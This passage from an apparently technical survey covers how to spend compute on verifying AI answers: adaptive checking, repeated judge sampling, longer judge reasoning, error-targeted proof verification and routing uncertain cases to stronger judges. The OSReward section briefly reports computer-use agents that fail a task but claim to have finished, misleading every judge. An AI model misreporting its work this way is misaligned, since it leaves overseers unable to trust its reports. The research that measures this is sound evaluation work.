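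Let c be the cost of writing and scoring an answer, d the cost of the expensive check, and h the probability that an answer with a given score will pass. If the system knows how h depends on the score, the best rule is to check an answer whenever h is above a threshold τ, which solves

d × E[max(h − τ, 0)] = τ × c.

The expected total compute is d/τ, which also explains the rule. Checking an answer uses d and, with probability h, saves the d/τ that the rest of the search would be expected to use. The check is therefore worthwhile when h × d/τ > d, or equivalently when h > τ. The equation has nearly the same form as the one for Pandora's box.

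For example, suppose writing an answer takes 1 unit of compute and checking it takes 10. A tenth of answers get a high score and pass 30% of the time, while the rest pass 1% of the time. The threshold for checking is a 0.15 chance of passing, so the system should check only the high-scoring answers. It would then use an average of 67 units to get an answer that passes, compared with 282 if it checked every answer. If a check took less than about a third as much compute as writing an answer, checking everything would use less compute overall.

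#### When the pass probabilities are unknown

In practice, h is unknown for a new problem, so Dughmi and colleagues propose ADAP, which needs only a ranking of the answers. It works in rounds, each using roughly twice as much compute as the last. In each round, it generates new answers, adds them to the unchecked ones from earlier rounds, and checks those with the highest scores, stopping when one passes. If higher scores never mean a lower chance of passing, ADAP's expected compute is at most 154 times the optimum. That constant is far too large to be a useful guarantee in practice, but the same constant holds for every problem the policy can solve.

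ADAP did much better than this in tests on competition math and programming, where a check took ten times as much compute as an answer. The main baseline wrote a fixed number of answers for every problem and checked a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones, with both numbers set high enough to solve every problem. It used 2.5 times as much compute as ADAP on math and 5.1 times as much on programming. With the same average compute as ADAP, a fixed plan solved 74% of the math problems and 88% of the programming problems, while ADAP solved them all.

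Two choices in the test design make these results look better than a developer should expect. The baseline used its full planned budget of answers and checks even if the first answer passed, so part of ADAP's advantage comes from stopping early. The tests also excluded every problem that the policy had failed in all 512 stored attempts, including 33 of the 60 math problems. ADAP has no rule for abandoning a problem, so one it can't solve would use up the rest of a shared budget.

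*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) gives a different rule for a system that can submit an answer without running the stronger verifier, which uses more compute. The rule accepts answers with high scores, rejects those with low scores, and sends only the uncertain ones to the stronger verifier. ADAP sends the top-ranked answers there because every submission has to pass that check. If a developer can tolerate some wrong submissions, checking an answer that is almost certainly right is a poor use of the budget. But the rule needs scores that are accurate probabilities, whereas ADAP only needs scores that rank the answers correctly.

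## Giving the verifier more compute on every problem

Once the policy has written its candidate answers, only the verifier can use more compute. Studies that hold the candidates fixed measure how much the verifier improves with more compute, but they don't test whether writing more answers would have been a better use of the budget.

A developer can give a generative verifier more compute by running it several times on the same candidates and combining the verdicts, or by letting it write a longer chain of reasoning before a single verdict. Repeated calls can run in parallel and work with almost any generative verifier, while longer reasoning takes more time and usually needs a model trained for it.

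### Sampling many judgements

DeepSeek trained a reward model called DeepSeek-GRM specifically for repeated sampling. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, built it from Gemma-2-27B to score answers to general questions, most of which no program can check. It works in four steps:

1. The model reads the question and all the candidates, then writes a list of principles, which are the criteria it considers important for this question.
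2. It writes a critique of the candidates based on those principles and gives each candidate a whole-number score from 1 to 10.
3. The system repeats the first two steps up to 32 times, shuffling the candidates, and adds up each candidate's scores.
4. In the full version, a second model (the meta reward model) rates the judgements, and the system adds up only the scores from the better half.

Adding up scores from several judgements gives a finer scale. One judgement scores an answer from 1 to 10, so two good answers can easily tie, while the total of 32 judgements can range from 32 to 320. Each judgement also uses its own principles, so one may include a criterion that another missed.

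The meta reward model is used because many of the principles do not help. In a preliminary test on difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o was right 76.1% of the time without principles and 75.9% with principles it had written itself. With only the principles that had led to correct verdicts, it reached 77.8%. This filtering requires knowing the correct verdict. The meta reward model learns to predict which judgements are correct, so it can filter them when the correct verdict is unknown.

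The table shows average accuracy at picking the better answer across four reward-model benchmarks.

| Judgements | All scores added up | Better half only |
|---|---|---|
| 1, sampled at random | 67.9 | |
| 1, most likely wording | 69.9 | |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

Going from 1 to 32 randomly sampled judgements raised the score by 3.1 points, or 4.9 with the meta reward model. Part of that gain reflects a weak starting point, because a single judgement scores higher, at 69.9, when the model always picks the most likely next word. Sampling 32 judgements beat that score by only 1.1 points, or 2.9 with the meta reward model, and most of the improvement came from the first eight.

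When the system used only the judgement that the meta reward model rated highest out of 32, it scored 71.5, slightly more than when it added up all 32.

PPE Correctness is the most relevant of the four benchmarks for selecting correct answers, because it tests whether a judge prefers verifiably correct answers to wrong ones. DeepSeek-GRM's score on it rose from 59.8 with one judgement to 60.4 with 32, and to 63.2 with the meta reward model. An ordinary reward model that Liu and colleagues trained from the same base model scored 66.7 in a single pass. DeepSeek-GRM did better than that model on two of the other three benchmarks, so its advantage is in judging general quality rather than correctness.

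Other judges gained less from repeated sampling. With eight samples instead of one, a standard LLM judge gained 0.6 points, and CLoud, a model that writes a critique and then outputs a numerical score, gained 0.3. CLoud's critiques varied a lot from sample to sample, but its scores barely changed, so averaging them had little effect.

### Reasoning longer before a verdict

The models in *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) read a question and two candidates, write a long chain of reasoning, and then name the better candidate. In training, they received a reward of +1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one, with no examples of good reasoning to copy. The researchers also trained judges on the same data to answer immediately, which makes it possible to measure what the reasoning adds. These are accuracies on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models:

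| Judge | Reasoning questions | Safety questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, answers immediately | 79.5 | 85.5 | 80.2 |
| 7B, reasons first | 90.0 | 80.7 | 82.2 |
| 32B, answers immediately | 90.9 | 89.5 | 90.4 |
| 32B, reasons first | 98.3 | 90.7 | 91.2 |

The large gains were on reasoning questions, which cover math and code, where a judge can find a mistake by working through the answer. The extra reasoning did little on other questions, and it made the smaller judge worse on safety questions.

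The researchers also varied the limit on how long the judges could reason. Accuracy rose with the limit for all three model sizes they tested. But the limit cut the reasoning off, so part of the difference may come from judges that had to answer before they had finished reasoning.

Voting also helped these models slightly. With 16 votes per question, the 32B judge went from 91.2 to 91.9 on RewardBench and the 7B judge from 82.2 to 84.8. In a more realistic test, the judges chose the best of 32 answers through a knockout tournament, which takes 31 comparisons. Five votes per comparison raised average accuracy from 77.4% to 79.7% for the 32B judge and from 66.8% to 68.2% for the 7B judge. If both write reasoning of similar length, five calls to the 7B judge use about as much compute as one call to the 32B judge. Compared with a single call to the 7B judge, a single call to the 32B judge was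 10.6 points more accurate, while five calls to the 7B judge were only 1.4 points more accurate.

The returns were even smaller with eight candidates per MATH problem. The 32B judge reached 90.0% with a tournament that used one vote per comparison, which takes 7 calls. It reached 90.5% by comparing every pair with eight votes each, which takes 224 calls.

### Why voting levels off

Taking many votes removes the randomness in a judge's verdicts and leaves the verdict it gives most often, which can be wrong. The same is true of majority voting over a policy's answers.

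Suppose the judge has a 30% chance of accepting each answer in one half of the wrong answers to a problem, and a 60% chance for each answer in the other half. The table shows how often a wrong answer passes a majority vote.

| Judge calls | Fools the judge 30% of the time | Fools the judge 60% of the time | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% | 45% |
| 3 | 22% | 65% | 43% |
| 9 | 10% | 73% | 42% |
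| 25 | 2% | 85% | 43% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Nine calls catch most of the less convincing wrong answers but let through more of the convincing ones. The average false acceptance rate hardly changes at first, then rises above its starting value with enough calls. With unlimited calls, it equals the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts more than half the time, which is 50% here.

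The effect on correct answers matters as well, because the precision ceiling depends on the ratio of the false acceptance rate to the true one. Iyengar uses this to derive an exact condition for when extra calls do harm. Let F₁ and T₁ be the false and true acceptance rates with one call, and F_k and T_k the rates with a majority of k calls. Extra calls lower the ceiling if

F_k / F₁ > T_k / T₁,

meaning that voting multiplies false acceptances by more than it multiplies true ones. A higher false acceptance rate isn't enough by itself. If voting raises false acceptances from 20% to 24% but true acceptances from 60% to 90%, the ceiling goes up.

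In the example above, suppose the pass rate is 20% and the judge accepts each correct answer 90% of the time on a single call. The ceiling is 33% with one call and 37.5% with nine. With unlimited calls it falls back to 33%, because voting raises both acceptance rates by the same factor. If the judge accepted each correct answer 95% of the time on a single call, the ceiling would be lower with unlimited calls than with one.

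#### Measurements with eight judges

Iyengar checked the condition on Llama-3.1-70B's answers to MATH-500 and GPQA questions. As in the planning test, the calls went to a random mix of eight judges, which should make their errors less alike than if one model had judged the same answer repeatedly.

On MATH-500, going from one verifier call per answer to nine raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.026. Acceptance of wrong answers rose from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.052, so the condition holds for the benchmark as a whole. Nine calls lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems, but the average ceiling stayed at about 72%. Verified success changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points, so the eight extra calls per answer made almost no difference.

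This is because the judges shared so many errors. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

On GPQA, by contrast, nine calls multiplied the acceptance of wrong answers by 0.75 and of correct answers by 1.07. The ceiling rose on 86% of the questions, and its average rose from 56.9% to 63.8%. Verified success rose by 1.2 points with four candidates per question, 3.3 points with 16, and 4.8 points with 64. The gain grew with the number of candidates because a larger pool contains more wrong answers for the judges to reject.

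A developer can't predict these gains reliably from average error rates. When Iyengar's planner used one pair of rates for all of GPQA, it predicted a gain of 10.0 points with 64 candidates instead of 4.8, because it didn't account for how much the judges' accuracy varied between questions. The planner predicted a gain of 4.6 points when it used the acceptance rates measured on individual answers in the pilot.

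### Longer reasoning or more votes

Longer reasoning often gives better results, including on problems where voting fails. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on proofs. They collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking each of the 1,860 steps as correct or incorrect.

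The judges also had to mark every step. Their score is the harmonic mean of the share of correct steps they accept and the share of incorrect steps they catch. A judge that accepts every step therefore scores zero, and weak judges came close to accepting every step. GPT-4.1 scored 24.7 for this reason.

Three of the models have a setting for how much they reason. Moving it from low to high raised gpt-oss-120B's score from 61.5 to 74.6 and gpt-oss-20B's from 59.7 to 70.9. GPT-5's score rose by 12% in relative terms, to 85.8.

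Pandit and colleagues then tried to match gpt-oss-20B's high-effort score by running it several times at low effort and taking a majority vote on each step. Using 4 to 16 votes instead of one made no meaningful difference. They suggest that checking a proof is a sequential task, so spending more time on each step helps, but combining several "rushed" judgements doesn't. They ran this test on only one small model.

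Their examples show the kind of mistake that voting is unlikely to fix. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that two polynomials were identical after showing only that they were equal at one point. Another model, Seed-OSS-36B, accepted the step without mentioning the gap. If a judge usually fails to check whether an argument covers every case, most of its votes will miss such a gap.

#### Judging code without running it

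*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) found similar results for models trained to judge computer programs. Each judge saw between two and five programs for the same task, exactly one of which passed every test, and had to pick that one without running any code. The judges came in three sizes and were trained with different limits on reasoning length. The table shows their average accuracy on four test sets, where guessing would get 32%.

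| Reasoning in training | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short explanations, up to 4,096 tokens | 35.4 | 50.1 | 54.3 |
| Long reasoning, up to 4,096 tokens | 37.8 | 51.3 | 62.7 |
| Long reasoning, up to 8,192 tokens | 42.6 | 56.8 | 68.9 |
| Long reasoning, up to 16,384 tokens | 44.4 | 65.1 | 80.5 |

Quadrupling the reasoning limit raised the largest judge's accuracy by nearly 18 points. Voting over several samples modestly improved the judges that reasoned at length but did not improve those that wrote short explanations. Judges with a higher reasoning limit were more accurate than those with a lower one at every number of votes.

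Training quality also mattered more than voting. With eight votes, judges that had learned only from their correct verdicts did worse than single-vote judges that had also learned from their mistakes.

Voting helped most where a judge often failed to give a verdict. One version of the 1.5B judge produced a readable answer only 43% of the time. Voting over eight samples raised its accuracy almost to that of a better-trained version, mainly because at least some of the samples contained a readable answer.

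The reasoning limit in this study applies during training, so a developer can't get the same gain by raising the limit on a judge that is already trained. Training the 14B judge cost about $37 per step with the highest limit and $9 with the lowest. The gain also reflects what the judge learned from reasoning for longer during training, and the experiment can't separate this from the benefit of reasoning for longer when the judge is in use.

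Longer reasoning also does not reliably improve every kind of judgement. On 300 RewardBench comparisons, Liu and colleagues found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did worse than a 236-billion-parameter judge they had fine-tuned for the task. The two models differ in more than the length of their reasoning, but the result is consistent with the small gains that *Reward Reasoning Model* reports outside math and code.

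### When different judges make the same mistakes

If one judge repeats its errors, an obvious remedy is to ask several. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *OSReward* on agents that use computers. They recorded 1,019 attempts at tasks on websites, phones and desktop computers. Three people labelled each attempt as a success or a failure, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. 27 models judged the attempts from the agent's last five screenshots and the text of its thoughts and actions.

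The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7% of the time. On a subset of 284 hard cases, it was right 69.7% of the time, no better than if it had called every attempt a failure.

More thinking improved the weakest judge tested by a few points and the strongest ones by almost nothing. Running a judge again on the same input changed 6% to 9% of its verdicts, so voting across repeated runs had little randomness to remove. A majority vote among the three best judges was about one point more accurate than the best judge alone, but used several times the compute.

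The judges misjudged the same attempts because they relied on the same misleading evidence. Changing which screenshots they saw changed their accuracy by less than half a point. Removing the text of the agent's thoughts and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points and changed 23% of the verdicts. When an agent fails but reports that it has finished, every judge reads the same false report. Accepting an incomplete task was the most common error for every judge and made up two-thirds of all errors.

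Sun and colleagues point out that at least one judge in the pool was right on 99% of the attempts. This is very little evidence that a better way of combining verdicts would improve accuracy much, because there are only two possible verdicts. A judge that always outputs "success" and one that always outputs "failure" would together reach 100% on the same measure.

#### Combining judges and reward models

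Weaver, a system from 2025, combines the outputs of many LLM judges and reward models into a single score. These verifiers are more varied than a group of LLM judges alone, so their errors should overlap less. Iyengar compared submitting the answer with the highest Weaver score to picking one that the LLM judges had accepted, using the same pool of answers.

On MATH-500, Weaver chose a correct answer 86% of the time with four candidates and 93% with 64, compared with about 81% for the judges. Additional judge calls had not improved accuracy on this benchmark. But on GPQA, Weaver chose correctly only about 43% of the time, while a single judge call per answer reached 46% to 49%.

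The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of combining verifiers, because the selection rule changes too. The reward models may also be part of the problem on GPQA. Bae found that nine of them were close to chance on its harder questions. Adding uninformative scores to a combination can make it worse, so a larger and more varied set of verifiers isn't automatically better.

### Asking a narrower question

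Another option is to change what each verifier call does. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied proofs that human experts would eventually have to check. The verifier had to reject as many invalid proofs as possible while rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones.

The baseline asked a model many times whether a whole proof was valid and rejected the proof if the share of "reject" votes passed a threshold. Some voting was necessary, because a single call to gpt-oss-120B rejected too many valid proofs. With 16 votes, the verifier rejected about 41% of the invalid solutions to Putnam competition problems while staying within the limit on rejecting valid ones. With 64 votes, it rejected 40%. On a set of research-level problems, it rejected 36% of invalid solutions with either number of votes.

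Their alternative, OSVerify, separates finding an error from confirming it:

1. A model splits the proof in two, then splits each half again, unless a part is already too simple to divide.
2. For the whole proof and each part, it lists possible errors and explains why each might invalidate the proof.
3. A validator looks at one proposed error at a time, with the full proof in view, and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or serious. It does this 16 times for each error.
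4. The proof's score is the largest share of "serious" verdicts that any of its errors received. The system rejects the proof if this score reaches a threshold.

The idea is that confirming a specific error is easier than finding one in a long proof. A judge that reads the whole proof may overlook the same gap every time, but once the gap is on the list, the validator has to consider it. The table shows the share of invalid proofs rejected under the 5% limit. All results use gpt-oss-120B, and the middle column uses the solutions from *Hard2Verify*.

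| Method | Putnam problems | Hard2Verify | Research problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 votes on the whole proof | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

At a pass rate of 10%, a system that kept exactly 95% of valid proofs and sampled until it accepted a proof would have a precision of at most 15% with voting, 26% with OSVerify and 50% with the trained validator, based on the Putnam figures.

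OSVerify uses a lot of compute, about 187,000 tokens per solution on Hard2Verify, so the comparison at equal compute matters more than the table. With about 128,000 tokens per solution on the Putnam problems, voting rejected 41% of the invalid proofs, OSVerify 86% and the trained version 95%. These results are higher than those in the table because Nie and colleagues chose the best combination of splitting and voting for each budget. They made that choice on the test proofs, which favours the method with more settings to adjust.

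They also chose the rejection thresholds using the test proofs. In a fairer test, they set the threshold using 100 other valid proofs. OSVerify then rejected 45 of the 58 invalid Putnam solutions and 2 of the 50 valid ones. Voting rejected no solutions, because the only safe threshold was higher than any proof could reach. When they allowed a 10% false rejection rate, voting rejected 17 invalid solutions and OSVerify rejected 47. The samples are small, but the difference is large.

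The gain was smaller when the baseline was already strong. With gpt-5-mini on Hard2Verify, voting rejected 82.9% of the invalid proofs and OSVerify 85.7%.

Nie and colleagues also used OSVerify, with stronger models, to review 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI. It found mistakes in every preprint, and human experts confirmed them, though the main results still held after corrections. Nie and colleagues didn't report how many of these mistakes voting would have found.

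Repeated calls were still useful inside OSVerify, where each vote concerned one proposed error. On the research problems, increasing the votes per error from 10 to 30 raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 39% to 57% when the system was not allowed to reject any valid ones. When it could reject up to 10% of valid proofs, a few votes were generally enough. The stricter limit requires distinguishing an error the validator labels serious 90% of the time from one it always labels serious, and ten votes are too few to do that reliably.

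## Sending more checking to the harder cases

A problem's pass rate is a poor guide to how much checking its answers need, because it measures how often the policy succeeds rather than how often the verifier errs. Some hard problems have answers that are easy to check. Finding the prime factors of a large number takes a lot of work, for example, but multiplying them together confirms the result at once. An easy problem can produce two answers that differ only in one subtle case, and a judge may struggle to choose between them.

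As with the Terminal-Bench tasks, extra checking can change the result only if the pool contains both correct and wrong answers. With five attempts at a pass rate of p, the probability of such a mixed pool is 1 − p^5 − (1 − p)^5, which is 94% at a pass rate of 0.5, 41% at 0.9, 23% at 0.05 and 1% at 0.002. Like the value of another attempt, this probability is small for both very easy and nearly hopeless problems. Even with a mixed pool, the benefit of more checking depends on how good the verifier is.

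### What another judge call adds

Suppose a judge has to choose between a correct answer and a wrong one, and a single call picks the correct one with probability q. If three independent calls vote, the correct answer wins with probability 3q² − 2q³. The two extra calls therefore raise the chance of a correct choice by

q(1 − q)(2q − 1).

| One call is right | Vote of three is right | Gain, points | Two calls disagree |
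|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.3% | +4.3 | 9.5% |
| 80% | 89.6% | +9.6 | 32% |
| 60% | 64.8% | +4.8 | 48% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 0 | 50% |
| 40% | 35.2% | −4.8 | 48% |
| 5% | 0.7% | −4.3 | 9.5% |

Extra calls help most when a single call is right about 79% of the time. They don't help when the judge does no better than chance, and they make the result worse when the judge usually picks the wrong answer. The hardest judgements should therefore get no extra calls of the same kind.

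These judgements are hard to identify from the verdicts alone. Two calls disagree 48% of the time whether each is right 60% or 40% of the time, but extra votes help in the first case and hurt in the second.

### How verifiers do on hard problems

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how a verifier's mistakes depend on the problem, the policy and the verifier itself. They tested GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks covering math, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. Each model wrote 64 answers to every problem, then judged a sample of answers from all 15 models, writing one check per answer. The researchers defined a problem's difficulty by the average pass rate of the 15 models.

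#### Correct answers to hard problems

Verifiers recognised correct answers less often as problems got harder. Their ability to reject wrong answers had no consistent relationship with difficulty.

Zhou and colleagues think this is because verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare the results. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag holding one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to hers, and the problem asks for the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. A small model correctly answered 1/3, but GPT-4o calculated 1/5 and rejected the answer. On the hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections included a mistake in solving the problem, according to another model that read the checks.

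These rejections do the most harm when correct answers are rare. At a pass rate of 10%, a verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has a precision ceiling of 25%. If it accepts only 60% of correct answers, the ceiling falls to 18%.

Even two Qwen3 models that reason at length before giving a verdict accepted fewer correct answers on harder problems. Unlike the other models, they also became worse at rejecting wrong answers as difficulty increased.

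#### Wrong answers from strong policies

The share of wrong answers a verifier caught depended heavily on which policy wrote them. On math problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. This comparison used only problems that every policy had answered wrongly at least once.

Weak models often contradict themselves or make basic arithmetic mistakes, while strong models are more likely to make one early error, such as missing a case, and reason consistently from it. Iyengar found a similar pattern with unit tests, which accepted more of the wrong programs written by stronger models. Upgrading the policy can therefore make the remaining errors harder to detect, even as it solves more problems.

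#### When a better verifier helps

A more capable verifier helped most reliably on problems of medium difficulty. Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy as the average of the share of correct answers a verifier accepted and the share of wrong answers it rejected, so guessing scores 50%. On problems with average pass rates of 40% to 50%, this accuracy rose steadily with the verifier's own pass rate on the same problems (correlation above 0.9).

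On math problems with average pass rates of 10% to 30%, accuracy levelled off at around 65%. In one group of hard problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both judged answers with about 70% accuracy. On the easiest problems, models that could solve nearly all of them still differed by about 10 points in how well they judged answers.

Some verifiers did worse than chance on hard reasoning questions with three options. If a verifier's own answer is always wrong, it will reject every correct answer from the policy. It will also accept half of the policy's wrong answers if those are split evenly between the two wrong options. Its accuracy is then 25%, and repeating the check would not help.

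Zhou and colleagues then compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers. Each model judged 64 answers per problem, and the researchers measured the accuracy of the answers it accepted. GPT-4o added little on the easiest and hardest problems, where neither verifier raised accuracy by more than about 10 points. The small model already recognised most correct answers to the easy problems, and both models judged answers to the hardest ones poorly.

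In a follow-up test, GPT-4o again added little on the hardest problems but did substantially better than the small model on problems that were hard but not the hardest. A stronger verifier may therefore be most useful in that range. A developer can look for the range by comparing two verifiers on labelled answers at each level of difficulty. Zhou and colleagues did this on half of their problems and correctly predicted where GPT-4o would be worth using on the other half.

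These experiments varied the verifier's quality, not how many times it checked each answer, and they used models that are weak by today's standards. Stronger verifiers would probably move the difficult range toward harder problems, though the mistakes of the policies they check would also be harder to catch.

### Slow checks when fast ones disagree

An allocation rule can also respond to signs that a particular judgement is hard. FlexiVe, a verifier that Zhong, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *Solve-Detect-Verify*, uses disagreement between quick checks:

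1. The model makes k fast checks of a complete solution, with almost no written reasoning. Each check identifies the first wrong step or reports that there is none.
2. The system calculates the share of checks that gave the most common result.
3. If this share reaches a threshold, the system accepts the result. Otherwise, it runs k/8 slow checks with full reasoning, or one if k is below 8, and uses their result instead.

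In an early test, slow checks used 27 to 40 times as much text as fast ones. At that ratio, 32 fast checks use about as much compute as one slow check, so the four slow checks that follow a disagreement use most of the compute.

The table shows results on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in math solutions. The scores combine accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions.

| Checks | Grade-school math | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
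|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 fast, slow only on disagreement | 82.8 | 83.3 | 79.2 | 73.4 | 79.7 |
| 128 fast, slow only on disagreement | 83.0 | 85.0 | 80.0 | 75.2 | 80.8 |
| 64 slow on every solution | 88.1 | 90.1 | 86.7 | 80.4 | 86.3 |

Quadrupling the number of fast checks raised the average by 1.1 points. Using slow checks on every solution raised it by another 5.5, with gains of at least 5 points on all four sets, including grade-school math. A likely reason is that fast checks sometimes agree on the wrong result, and the system then never runs a slow one. How much this matters is unclear from the comparison, because the method that used slow checks on every solution also used 64 slow votes per solution instead of at most 16.

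FlexiVe saves compute. On MATH, the version with eight fast checks scored higher than its base model while generating about a third as much text, but FlexiVe had also received extra training. The main comparisons don't include a version that runs slow checks on the same number of randomly chosen solutions, so we can't tell how much the disagreement rule contributed.

#### Choosing step by step

*Dyve* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, introduced a verifier that varies how much it writes about each step. It outputs a plus sign for a step that looks clearly correct and can write an analysis of up to 8,192 tokens for a doubtful one. It learned this from examples in which a reasoning model had marked clear steps with a plus sign and examined uncertain ones in detail.

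Adding these detailed examples to the training data raised the ProcessBench score from 56.0 to 58.3 on MATH and from 37.7 to 47.2 on the harder Omni-MATH set. The larger gain on Omni-MATH is evidence that extra checking can help more on harder problems. But the added examples also taught the model what good analysis looks like, so the gain doesn't come only from checking doubtful steps for longer.

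FlexiVe later averaged 79.7 using 32 fast checks, compared with 55.8 for Dyve. It judges the whole solution before deciding whether to check further, which avoids a separate decision at every step. The two verifiers had different training, so their scores don't show which kind of allocation is better.

### Passing unfamiliar cases to a stronger judge

A reward model may be unsure because two answers are almost equally good, or because it saw few similar answers in training. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that a stronger judge is more likely to help with unfamiliar answers than with nearly equal ones. People may also disagree about which of two nearly equal answers is better, so there may be no better verdict.

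One system uses a reward model that compares two answers and produces both a preference and a measure of how far the pair is from the model's training data. If that distance passes a threshold, the system sends the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. A narrow preference alone doesn't trigger this.

The system was tested on RM-Bench, which has 11,943 comparisons designed to detect judges that favour style over content. The table shows accuracy when DeepSeek-R1 judged the least familiar pairs and when it judged the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

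| Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Least familiar pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Sending 44% of the pairs produced 69% of the improvement from sending them all. Random selection produced 45%, almost exactly its share of the calls. Unlike the FlexiVe results, this comparison isolates the benefit of choosing which cases get more checking.

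The advantage is smaller when measured in time, because the judge took longer on unfamiliar pairs. At the 44% level, the whole test took 3,007 seconds with the routing rule and 2,615 seconds with random selection. Interpolating between the measurements gives random selection an estimated accuracy of about 78.5% at 3,007 seconds, which reduces the routing rule's advantage from 4.8 points to about 3.4.

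Most of the improvement was in math and code. With 44% of pairs sent to the judge, accuracy rose from 59.5% to 83.5% on math and from 54.2% to 78.3% on code, but only from 67.1% to 73.2% on chat. On code, the reward model was close to guessing, while DeepSeek-R1 was right 87.8% of the time when it judged every pair. On these comparisons, the larger model could find mistakes that the reward model missed. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit would be much smaller on problems too hard for both models.

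Xu and colleagues designed the system to provide feedback during training, where its benefit was modest. When the routing rule sent about 18% of training pairs to the judge, the resulting policy won 29.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. It won 28.5% when a similar number of pairs were sent at random and 28.1% without the judge.

### More calls for noisier scores

With only one judge, a developer can still vary the number of calls. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, propose giving more calls to answers whose scores vary more. They assume that each answer has a true score and that every judge call returns it plus a random error with variance σ². The average of n calls then has an error variance of σ²/n. To keep the largest error as small as possible, σ²/n should be equal for all answers, so n should be proportional to σ².

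Suppose two answers have score variances of 0.25 and 0.09 and share 34 judge calls. The rule gives 25 calls to the noisier answer and 9 to the other. Each answer's average score then has a standard error of 0.10. With 17 calls each, the standard errors would be 0.12 and 0.07.

The rule reduces the largest error but not the average variance. The two variances add up to 0.02 under either split, and the rule gives the same total as an equal split for any number of answers with any variances. Neyman's rule, which makes n proportional to σ, gives the two answers about 21 and 13 calls and reduces the total to 0.0188.

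Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, derive both rules from one formula. The budget for each answer should be proportional to

(cσ²)^(m/(m+2)),

where c is the cost of a judge call and m determines how heavily large errors count. If the goal is to reduce the sum of squared errors, m is 2 and the result is Neyman's rule. As m grows, only the largest error matters and the result is Saha and colleagues' rule.

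Developers don't know the variances in advance, so Saha and colleagues' method first estimates them by making the same number of calls on every answer. It then gives each additional call to the answer with the highest estimated σ²/n, deliberately overestimating the variance when there is little data. On HelpSteer2, a collection of answers with human ratings, the researchers report that the method reached the same worst-case error as the closest practical alternative with about half the calls. The less noisy scores also correlated more strongly with the human ratings.

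#### The judge's average opinion

The "true score" in this analysis is the average the judge would give over unlimited calls, and that average can be wrong. Suppose a judge overlooks a gap in a proof and gives it 9 out of 10 every time. The score has no variance, so the rule assigns the proof few calls and treats the estimate as accurate. If the judge noticed the gap half the time, the score would vary a lot and the proof would get many more calls.

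If a judge's average differs from an answer's real quality by b, the expected squared error is

b² + σ²/n.

More calls reduce only σ²/n. In the example with 34 calls, suppose the judge overrates the less noisy answer by 0.4. After nine calls, the typical error in that answer's average score is 0.41, and unlimited calls would reduce it only to 0.40.

This matters more when a system can choose between judges. For each answer, Lee and colleagues' optimal allocation uses only the judge with the lowest product of cost and variance. A judge that gives nearly everything 7 out of 10 has very low variance, so the formula would select it for almost every answer. The formula assumes that every judge gives the correct score on average, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge is an idealisation that may be roughly true after calibration.

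### Finding the prompts where a better choice matters

Extra checking is worthwhile only where the judge may have picked the wrong answer and a better one is available. Extra calls on an answer that is clearly behind don't help, even if its score is noisy, because a system can pick the best answer without scoring every candidate accurately.

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested how well a developer can identify these prompts. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 user prompts from Chatbot Arena, and the system chose the highest-scoring answer. Measured by the dataset's reference scores, these choices captured 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have made over random ones.

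Landesberg then replaced the judge's choice with the best answer on a limited share of prompts. Because these corrections are perfect, the test measures how well a rule picks the prompts to correct. Extra judge calls would bring smaller gains. The table shows the results of correcting a quarter of 500 prompts.

| Prompts that get a correction | Average quality | Share of the possible gain over random |
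|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.798 | 0% |
| Smallest gap between the top two scores | 0.800 | 5% |
| Widest intervals stated by the judge | 0.808 | 26% |
| Largest actual benefit | 0.836 | 100% |

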